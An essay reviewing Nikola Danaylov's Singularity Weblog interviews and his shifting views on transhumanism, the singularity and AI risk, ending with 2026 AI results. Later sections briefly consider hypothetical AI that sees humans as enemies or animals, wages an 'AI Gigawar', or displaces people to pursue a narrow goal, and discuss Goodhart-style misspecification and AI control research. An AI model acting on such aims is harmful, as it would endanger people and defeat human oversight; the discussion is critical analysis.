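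In *The Turing Test Trail to Turmoil* (2015), an essay on Danaylov's weblog that quotes Minsky's remark, Charles Edward Culpepper blames Turing himself. Turing refused to settle the question "Can machines think?" by something like an opinion poll, but Culpepper argues that the interrogator in Turing's test is in effect a voter. Politicians and advertisers win people over with fairly crude tricks, and a machine could do the same.

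This objection is good against a five-minute chat but weaker against a long session in which an expert can ask for anything, including that the machine learn a new game on the spot. Even passing such a strict test, though, would show only that the machine behaves like a person, not that it has a person's intelligence. In *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, Warwick and Shah (2015) reject the idea that a singularity would immediately follow a pass.

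Minsky also told Danaylov that progress in AI had stalled. 33rd Square's *Marvin Minsky Calls the Turing Test a Joke* (2013) reports his explanation that bright young researchers couldn't find jobs. According to Danaylov's *Marvin Minsky on AI* (2013), Minsky worked mainly on giving machines common sense in those years. Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people hardly notice they have, such as the fact that you can pull something with a string but not push it. He didn't expect to find the answer by cataloguing the brain's parts. In an older conversation that Danaylov reposted as *Kurzweil Interviews Minsky* (2014), he said that studying the parts first had worked in physics but would not explain even a computer.

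Noam Chomsky's interview appeared that October. It started late and was rushed, and Danaylov admits in *Noam Chomsky on AI: The Singularity is Science Fiction!* (2013) that he was nervous and muddled some of his questions. Chomsky dismissed two IBM machines as little more than publicity: Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

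Chomsky argues that a program is a theory written in a notation a machine can execute, so we should judge it as we judge any theory, by whether it gives "insight and understanding." He thought that these programs gave neither, and that we are "eons away" from designing a theory of being smart.

Astronomy illustrates his point. For centuries astronomers predicted the positions of the planets by adding circles to circles until the calculations matched their observations. The resulting tables were useful, but even more accurate ones would not have explained why planets move. Similarly, an engineer can build a machine that beats every chess grandmaster without learning anything new about how a grandmaster thinks.

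The weak point in this argument is that an engineering success can still rule out a theory. Chomsky has long argued that children couldn't learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with some of it. Language models learn fluent grammar with none built in, so a general learning method can be enough, although the models are trained on far more language than any child hears. Chomsky was not persuaded, and Fortune (2023) reported his view that chatbots like ChatGPT are not true intelligence.

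Chomsky also complains about forecasts. In Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover (Video)*, he says he has heard for 60 years that some marvel is six months away, and asks people to come back when robots are as creative as a four-year-old. Sixty years of bad forecasts are a reason to distrust the forecasters, but they don't show that human-level AI is impossible.

### Can a computer simulate a brain?

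Neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and mathematician Ronald Cicurel say that human-level AI is impossible. Their book *The Relativistic Brain* argues that no Turing machine can simulate a brain. (A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can, in principle, carry out any calculation a digital computer can.) Danaylov interviewed them for 90 minutes in 2015 and got through about half his questions.

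*Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a post on a personal blog, goes through the argument step by step:

1. There are two kinds of information. Shannon information, named after the founder of information theory, is pure syntax, strings of symbols without meaning. "Gödelian" information carries meaning, and Turing machines can't handle it.
2. Neurons fire in a roughly digital way, but their activity also produces electromagnetic fields. The white matter, the brain's wiring, acts as a set of biological coils.
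3. These fields combine across the brain and act back on the neurons. They process information in analogue form, meaning with continuous quantities instead of separate digits.
4. Consciousness, pain and dreams arise from these fields. The information is part of the physical tissue, so nobody can extract it and run it on something else.
5. The brain is therefore a "hypercomputer", more powerful than any Turing machine, and mind uploading is a fantasy.

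The third and fourth steps don't establish the fifth. Engineers routinely simulate electromagnetic fields on digital computers to whatever accuracy they need. A digital computer is unable to simulate an analogue process only if the process depends on infinitely fine detail, and noise in the brain would probably destroy such detail. The argument needs a separate proof that the brain's fields do something no computer can approximate. The distinction between two kinds of information mostly assumes this.

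According to Danaylov's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (2015), Nicolelis and Cicurel list 23 predictions that could falsify their theory. One is that the coils stop working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. If that were true, it would suggest that the fields have something to do with consciousness, but a computer might still be able to model them. The argument also concerns only copies of brains. It would rule out mind uploading, but a builder like Goertzel, who isn't trying to copy a brain, could accept nearly all of it.

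### Gary Marcus in 2012 and 2019

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks people can build AGI but keep choosing the wrong approach. Danaylov invited him in December 2012 because of an article in *The New Yorker* attacking Kurzweil's theory that the mind is essentially a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Marcus regards the mind as a "kluge", a clumsy assembly of whatever parts were available to evolution, so he doubts that one neat principle will explain it. In *Gary Marcus on AI* (2012), they discussed why the best approach to AI lay between neuroscience and psychology, and several projects to model or emulate brains.

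By September 2019 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had become the dominant approach to AI. DeepMind's programs had beaten the best human players at the board game Go. Marcus had sold one AI company to Uber and founded another, Robust.AI. *Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI* (2019) covers topics including the limits of deep learning, whether people can trust it, and the difference between closed and open systems. Go is a closed system because its rules never change and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A city street is an open system, where a program may encounter something new at any moment.

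In 2012 he criticised a theory of how minds work, while in 2019 he questioned whether AI products worked, even though they did impressive things. Both times he argued that recognising patterns is only part of intelligence. He proposes combining neural networks with systems that reason using explicit symbols and rules.

Looking back at the first interview in a 2026 note, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Gary Marcus on AI*, Danaylov credits Marcus with seeing that scale alone would not be enough, and says that AI labs are now pursuing the hybrids Marcus recommended. He also points out that Marcus "bet big on neuroscience" and that the breakthroughs came from elsewhere. That seems fair, since Marcus was better at identifying what was missing than at predicting where progress would come from.

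### Religion, branding and the podcast after ChatGPT

Two novelists treated the singularity as a new form of religion. Cory Doctorow, who described himself to Danaylov as a militant atheist, called it a "progressive apocalypse" in *Cory Doctorow on AI* (2012). He had earlier written, in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, that he couldn't tell whether it was a technical belief system or a spiritual one. Greg Bear's episode, *SciFi Master Greg Bear* (2014), is subtitled "The Singularity is the Secular Apotheosis", where apotheosis means the raising of a human to a god. Together, the two phrases describe the end of the old world and the elevation of those who live through it. They help explain why the idea attracts people, but its appeal has no bearing on whether anyone can build human-level AI.

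Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, made a harsher version of this criticism on the podcast in July 2025, by which time large companies had invested fortunes in such ideas. Danaylov's favourite quotations in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech's Future Myths* (2025) include "Silicon Valley has confused science fiction with science — and science with branding." Becker calls AI overlords and colonies on Mars distractions from present problems.

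On StarTalk, a science talk show, Becker also raised technical objections. He questioned whether intelligence is a single number that can grow exponentially, and said that Moore's law has already run into physical and economic limits. These are good objections to Kurzweil's curves but weaker ones to human-level AI, because the brain produces human-level intelligence under the same physical laws, using 20 watts.

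Angus Fletcher, who moved from neuroscience to the study of stories, argued in 2025 that AI will never replace human "storythinking". Singularity Weblog had introduced him at an earlier interview as having a proof that AI can't replicate human creativity. In the proof, which he published in the journal *Narrative* in 2021, Fletcher reasons that computer circuits carry out logical operations, which state timeless relations such as "A equals B", while stories and plans depend on one thing causing another. He thinks neurons can represent causation and circuits can't. But a weather program runs on those same circuits and represents how a drop in pressure causes wind. Knowing what a single circuit does is little help in working out what a program made of billions of operations can represent.

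Since ChatGPT's release, the programme has spent less time on whether AGI is possible and more on who has power over whom. Of the nine episodes from 320 to 328 on Singularity Weblog's list, only one has a guest who is building AGI, Tarifi. The other guests include Petter Törnberg on "algorithmic tyranny", Eve Poole on programming humanity into machines, and the logician Graham Priest. The episodes included one startup's unverified claim and almost nothing from the laboratories that were making most of the progress in AI.

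### What AI in late 2026 can settle

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures in analysis, in every dimension.

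The field Minsky described as stalled has clearly restarted, and nobody could dismiss this proof as publicity, as Chomsky did with Deep Blue. The proof is also a problem for Fletcher's position, unless creativity excludes mathematics. Lean partly supports Marcus, since it works by exact symbolic rules and looks like half of the hybrid he wanted. But the models found the proof on 18 October and it went into Lean the next day, so the symbolic half only checked the proof.

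Other evidence supports the sceptics. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that no model met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the results show the unreliability outside closed problems that Marcus described in 2019. Proofs are closed problems, like Go, in that a computer can check with certainty whether the answer is right.

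Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, recounts how Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and how Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester agrees with Huang that the label applies. It defines AGI as software that learns new skills, collaborates and builds tools, and thinks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just about qualifies. It accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten requirements in a bet he has offered look more like tests for superintelligence.

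Forrester's main evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games. Earlier models had scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% when run with the test organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved its memory. But Astra loses what it learns when the session ends. Tarifi promised to fix this problem, which is real whether or not his model solves it. If AGI has to manage the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, Epoch's results mean that the models it tested are not yet AGI.

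None of this refutes the philosophical claims, and no benchmark score could refute them. Nicolelis and Cicurel can say that a formal proof is pure syntax, which they always accepted that computers could handle, and that no amount of syntax makes a mind.

Chomsky's point about explanation still holds, but for a different reason. In 2013 he could assume that somebody had written the program and could at least say what it did. Training, rather than a programmer, set the billions of numbers inside OpenAI's models, and researchers can learn very little from reading them about how the models found the proof. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't help either, because it confirms that every step follows but doesn't explain why anyone would think of taking it.

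If Chomsky also meant that we need a theory of intelligence before we can build an intelligent machine, he was probably wrong, since developers have got this far without one. To answer his actual question, researchers would have to examine how trained models work internally, state the principles they find, and show that those principles also predict something about people, such as which mistakes children make when learning to talk and which they never make.

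## Danaylov's own views on transhumanism, technology and AI

Danaylov has taken both sides of the arguments he puts to his guests. In 2010 he called on transhumanists to overthrow death, and by 2026 he was calling the singularity a religion. The change took years, and he still holds parts of his earlier view.

### The dilemma and the manifesto

*Hamlet's Transhumanist Dilemma* (2010), a poem Danaylov posted that September, is modelled on Hamlet's "To be, or not to be". Its speaker wonders whether it is nobler to run DNA on ancient biological hardware or binary code on a supercomputer. The computer would end sickness, ageing and death, but he might no longer be human. The full text, which Danaylov reposted as *Hamlet's Transhumanist Dilemma* (2016), ends without an answer. The speaker can't say what being human is, and asks why he is afraid to lose something he doesn't know.

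Danaylov thought he had the answer when he posted *A Transhumanist Manifesto* (2010) in December. It opens with an echo of Rousseau ("everywhere is in chains") and closes with one of Marx and Engels, telling transhumanists that they have "nothing to lose but their biology". The version he republished as *A Transhumanist Manifesto [Redux]* (2016) makes four main claims:

- Biology imprisons intelligence through death, bad memory and slow learning.
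- Being human is a process with no fixed essence, so people lose nothing essential by changing themselves.
- Technological evolution is faster than natural selection and "better by design", so people should take control of it.
- Consciousness depends on intelligence and not on the brain, so it could exist in something other than living tissue.

The manifesto gives no argument for the last claim, although the hope of minds without bodies depends on it. If consciousness needs a living brain, as Nicolelis and Cicurel believe, people who uploaded themselves would die.

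The manifesto also sets three conditions, because "not all change is progress". People must respect every sentient being, whether made of flesh or silicon. Intelligence must include empathy and compassion, and must try to minimise suffering. Danaylov's later insistence on ethics was therefore already present in his most enthusiastic work.

In *Transhumanist Manifestos and Dilemmas* (2024), Danaylov looked back over what he counted as fifteen years, which would date the first drafts to 2009. He now prefers the dilemma to the manifesto. Manifestos call for action, he writes, but they are often naïve and "dangerously" utopian, and he worries about people who are ready to use violence to build a new world. He thinks dilemmas offer little guidance but reflect the world's complexity more honestly.

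### Guests who hope to defeat death

The manifesto doesn't explain how to overthrow death, but several guests proposed ways to do it. One of them, Max More, ran Alcor, the cryonics company Danaylov toured and filmed. Alcor cools people to the temperature of liquid nitrogen soon after they are declared dead. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved this way, but Alcor's members hope that the brain structures that store memory and personality outlast legal death, and that doctors will one day be able to repair the rest.

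Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, wants to keep people alive so that they don't need cryonic preservation. He regards ageing as a build-up of damage that medicine could repair periodically. The repairs needn't be perfect at first. A person's remaining life expectancy normally falls by a year with each year that passes, but it would stop falling if new treatments added more than a year every year. De Grey calls this "longevity escape velocity". It requires an unbroken run of medical advances, and people who never aged could still die in accidents.

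The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth works on preserving the brain so that someone could later scan its wiring and run the mind on a computer. This wouldn't require reviving the tissue, but the wiring would need to contain everything that matters. It also leaves a puzzle about identity. If a scan could produce a working copy while the original was still alive, there would be two people, and the original would have little reason to regard the copy's survival as their own.

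Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote *Against Transhumanism*, denies that a map of the connections between neurons is enough to simulate a brain. Neurons also process information through the interactions of molecules, so a simulation might need far more detail. Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* groups Jones with Francis Fukuyama as a "bioconservative" who finds transhumanism dehumanising. But Jones's objection to uploading is mainly practical, so it should concern even people who want to be uploaded.

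### From believer to critic

Danaylov credits one guest, the Canadian science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, with changing his outlook. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (2026), Danaylov writes that Schroeder told him to use the singularity as only one lens among several, and that this "shattered" his habit of explaining the whole world with a single model. He uses coloured glasses to make the same point in the introduction to his 2017 book.

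According to *The Hammer of AI* (2026), Danaylov read Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2006 and found meaning, purpose and a community in it. He took almost a decade to notice that it worked like a religion, with prophets, a promise of resurrection and an inevitable salvation. This suggests his views changed around 2015, but he republished the manifesto in March 2016, so the change was not abrupt. Singularity Weblog titled a 2020 interview with him "We Need Ethics and Commitment, Not Transhumanism" and described his ideas on the subject as "inconsistent, and evolving" in its summary.

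Danaylov no longer believes that defeating ageing and death would be enough, but he has never said that the technology won't work. In a 2021 keynote, he still listed ageing and "even death" among the things people might defeat.

### Technology as the how

His replacement for the manifesto is a slogan, "technology is the how, not the why or what". He developed the argument behind it from *Technology is NOT Enough*, published in October 2016, to *Get Your Why before AI* (2024). It runs roughly as follows:

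1. Technology is a means. It helps people do things but can't tell them what to do or why.
2. It amplifies whatever aims people bring to it, good or bad.
3. Many of the worst problems persist although people already have the means to solve them, so the missing ingredient is will or wisdom.
4. More powerful technology in the same unwise hands will do more damage.
5. People should therefore work out their purposes first, or as he puts it, "get our why before we get AI".

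Danaylov supports the first premise with the Greek roots of "technology", which he translates as discourse about how things are gained. Etymology can't show what technology does today, but the premise is plausible without it.

The third premise has better support. In 2016 he pointed out that 800 million people were starving although the world knew how to feed them. In the 2021 keynote he compared the United States with Canada, which has fewer billionaires and less advanced technology, and said that the American death rate from COVID-19 was two and a half times Canada's. Since both countries had modern medicine, much of the difference probably came from policy and behaviour.

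His other main example, climate change, is weaker. In 2016 he wrote that we have "all the technology" to move beyond fossil fuels and meat. By 2021 he had changed this to "most, maybe even all". People's willingness to act also depends on what the alternatives cost. Someone who won't give up cheap petrol for the planet's sake may happily buy a cheaper electric car, so a better "how" can get people to act when they had seemed unwilling.

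Danaylov has gradually qualified the second premise himself. In 2019 he wrote that technology has no essence of its own and reflects ours. Two years later he added that it "brings its own biases", and in 2026 he agreed with historians that it is never neutral. This matters to the conclusion because people can't always settle their purposes before they pick their tools. A city built for cars, for example, gives its residents reasons to drive.

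In March 2018 London Futurists, a discussion group chaired by David Wood, held an online debate on Danaylov's thesis that technology will not save the world and "never" has. The announcement also listed achievements an optimist would cite, including the green revolution in agriculture, which freed hundreds of millions of people from the risk of starvation, and the doubling of lifespans. These examples refute "never" if saving a great many lives counts as saving the world. They don't refute his later, more careful claim that technology is necessary but not sufficient, which few optimists would dispute.

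The panel's questions also covered the risks of relying on technology too little, which Danaylov's essays hardly consider. For example, if agronomists had waited for humanity to become wise before breeding better wheat, many people would have starved.

### The case against Singularity University

Danaylov has directed most of his criticism at Singularity University, where he studied in 2011. In November 2015, at a meetup the school had organised in the Netherlands, he said that it was neither about the singularity nor a university. According to *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2015), the school's president, Rob Nail, phoned Danaylov soon after he published the talk and told him that he had made some good points and some bad ones, but did not specify which.

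In a March 2017 essay, Danaylov attacks the school's promise to solve "humanity's grand challenges". He argues that each challenge is partly political, and that a school can't solve them without changing the distribution of wealth and power. He cites its home state, California, which had plenty of billionaires and technology, yet 20.6% of its people lived in poverty by his figure. California ranks as the poorest state only when the cost of living is taken into account, but that supports his argument, because housing costs depend heavily on political decisions about what people may build.

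*On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential* (2018) applies the how/why argument to the school's slogan, "Be Exponential". Exponential growth is only a pattern of increase, and the slogan leaves out what should increase. Danaylov gives the Black Death as an example, and the closing lines add carbon dioxide, plastic pollution and "grey goo", hypothetical self-copying nanomachines that consume everything. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but whether it is fair to the school depends on what its students built. A student designing a cheap water filter could accept everything Danaylov says about politics and still want to make it.

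### Ten reasons to fear, and ten not to

Danaylov wrote both of the weblog's popular lists about the singularity, *Top 10 Reasons We Should Fear The Singularity* (2012) and *Top 10 Reasons We Should NOT Fear The Singularity* (2012). Michael Dedrick turned them into infographics in 2015, and Danaylov confirms in his post introducing each one that he wrote the original text.

| | Reasons to fear | Reasons not to fear |
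|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extinction | Immortality |
| 2 | Slavery | Freedom |
| 3 | World War III | Utopia |
| 4 | Economic collapse | Abundance, peace and prosperity |
| 5 | A "Big Brother" AI | Environmental sustainability |
| 6 | Alienation and loss of humanity | The end of capitalism and alienated labour |
| 7 | Environmental catastrophe | Space and time travel |
| 8 | Loss of history and knowledge | Preserving history |
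| 9 | Computronium and Matrioshka brains | Computronium and Matrioshka brains |
| 10 | Fear of change | Embracing change |

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and a Matrioshka brain is a computer built around a star from dismantled planets. Danaylov used the same passage about them in both lists, leaving readers to decide whether the prospect is good or bad.

Danaylov presents the fears in his first list as the most popular ones, so the list is more a survey than a forecast. In the second list, he compares the singularity to flying, which is dangerous for people who are ignorant or unprepared. But aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes, and nobody would be left to do this after human extinction.

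In 2017 Danaylov told an interviewer why he was ["not worried about AI going evil"]. He went further in his July 2021 keynote, accusing people who warn of an existential threat from AI of misunderstanding or misrepresenting the issue. He compared them to a sheep that spends its life fearing the wolf and is eaten by the shepherd. He said the real danger was people, but in the same speech he allowed for the possibility of an "AI Gigawar" and human extinction.

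*Chapter 11* (2021), on "The AI Story", appeared three weeks later and partly reconciles the two. Danaylov argues that an AI will get its idea of itself from the people who create it. A military AI will probably divide humans into allies and enemies, and a commercial one into customers and products, while an open-source one might see them as parents or friends. He expects the first two, given who is funding AI. An AI that came to see itself as the peak of evolution might treat people as people treat animals. By his figures, people kill 73 billion land animals and 1.3 trillion aquatic animals a year. He thinks humans and machines may coexist if AI's makers get the story right.

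The danger begins with people, but a machine at war with humanity is a threat wherever its ideas came from. Danaylov's account also leaves out a machine that has no grand idea of itself but displaces people so it can calculate more digits of pi.

In Mind Matters' *Danaylov* (2021), Caitlin Cory of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, asks how people could get AI's origin story right when they can't agree on humanity's. Her appeal to disputes about Darwin is weak, but she is right that the chapter doesn't explain how anyone would give a machine a story and ensure the machine kept it. Cory also thinks Danaylov overrates AI, and that dictators using it are a likelier danger than AI overlords. Danaylov worries about such people too, and in the keynote he cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people hand their thinking over to machines and other people with machines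 enslave them.

In these essays, Danaylov gives neither a date nor a probability for AGI. In the chapter, he says only that most experts expect AI to equal human intelligence eventually. This fits his view that a futurist should not predict the future, but it makes his warnings hard to act on. For example, a government would reasonably spend far more to prevent a war with a 20% chance of happening than one with a one-in-a-million chance.

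He is more definite about regulation. Singularity Weblog's 2025 posts include "Above the Law", which attacks technology companies for lobbying to block AI regulation for ten years. Another contrasts a conference where experts called for safety rules with the AI Action Summit in Paris, which pushed for faster development. Regulation is a more practical approach than his 2019 claim that we can't fix technology "unless we fix ourselves first", because a law can require a company to test its product without first changing the people who run it.

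### When a good purpose goes wrong

In April 2026, one of Danaylov's readers asked whether a system could do harm systematically even if its makers meant well and nothing was broken. In *The Why Is a Discipline* (2026), Danaylov answered yes and amended his argument to say that a good "why" is necessary but not enough.

Danaylov explains this by Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". He attributes the sentence to the economist Charles Goodhart, but the wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, according to the glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*.

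YouTube's recommendations are the better of his two examples. The company wanted to recommend videos people would value but couldn't measure value directly. Its engineers used watch time instead, which seems reasonable because people usually switch off what they dislike. Suppose a viewer learns to fix a tap from a five-minute video, then spends 40 minutes on a conspiracy video they later regret watching. The second video scores eight times higher on watch time, so the system recommends it. Video-makers notice what gets recommended and produce more of it, which makes watch time an even worse measure of value.

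Danaylov acknowledges that later research found users' own choices drove much of the viewing of extremist videos, so the size of the harm is uncertain. YouTube's motives may also have been less pure than he assumes, because longer viewing sells more advertising. His other example is a hiring tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to avoid human bias. Amazon trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". This is really a case of bad training data, since past hiring was already a poor guide to merit before anyone made it a target.

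One reply is to measure more things. *Don't want Goodhart specify the variables more*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a salesman who is paid for each car he sells and so sells them at a loss. If his pay also depends on profit, he no longer has a reason to do this. Adding a variable works when it is known and easy to measure, but regret over a wasted evening is much harder to measure than profit.

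Danaylov proposes re-examining the purpose for as long as the system runs. But YouTube's system would have kept maximising minutes watched even if its engineers had regularly reaffirmed that they wanted to serve viewers, because the fault was in how that purpose was translated into the system. Getting a machine to follow a chosen purpose is an unsolved "how" problem, which Russell and Christiano work on, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about ethics.

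This makes the order of Danaylov's slogan risky. He ended the 2021 keynote by saying that the "how" is "only needed later". But research on controlling AI may take decades, and if it waits until people agree on their purposes, the AI may be built before the research is finished.

### A story up for grabs

Danaylov's recent essays are mostly about inevitability. In the July 2026 interview, he called Silicon Valley's belief in an unstoppable march of technology "a prison" and said the future is a story people can still write. He grew up in communist Bulgaria, where textbooks taught the inevitable future as science. *NOT Logic, BIOLogic* (2026) adds that believing a technology is inevitable relieves the people building it of responsibility, whether or not the belief is true. In the same essay, he concedes that Kurzweil's curves of computing power are real and warns readers that he now profits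 from doubting Kurzweil as he once profited from quoting him.

His evidence is that steel mills, radio and atomic energy served both communism and democracy. This shows that a technology doesn't determine the politics of the country that uses it, but not that countries could have done without steel, since both sides built the mills. People disagree about whether anyone can refuse to build AGI while rivals press ahead, and his example suggests that refusing is hard.

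In *There Is No Formula* (2026), Danaylov argues that AI can solve complicated problems but not complex ones. He counts protein folding and orbital mechanics as complicated, and so solvable with enough computing. He counts love, death and a meaningful life as complex, and says they "can only be lived". He illustrates complexity with the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under one another's gravity, which has no simple general formula. But that is a problem in orbital mechanics, which he lists as computable, and space agencies routinely calculate such orbits step by step.

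Part of the claim, that no AI can live a person's life for them, is true by definition, but it is equally true of a spouse or a priest. *The Hammer of AI* also makes two testable claims, that AI can't tell people whether to leave a marriage and that those who delegate their thinking to it become worse at thinking. To test the first, researchers could follow people who took advice from an AI and people who took it from a counsellor, and compare their regrets after five years. To test the second, they could let one of two groups use AI for a year, then take it away and test both groups' reasoning.

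Danaylov offers one "falsifiable wager", that a machine will stop being our tool on the day it decides for itself what matters, "without borrowing an ounce from living beings". He gives no deadline and no way to tell that the day has come. A model trained on human writing cannot meet this condition, whatever it does, because it has already borrowed a great deal.

People would also fail, since children learn much of what matters from their parents. Even Stanislav Petrov, Danaylov's model of human judgement, relied on what he had been taught. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, dismissed a computer's warning of five American missiles because his training had led him to expect a real attack to involve hundreds. A fairer wager would give a machine the same training, test it on false alarms it had never seen, and count how often it also decided not to report an attack.
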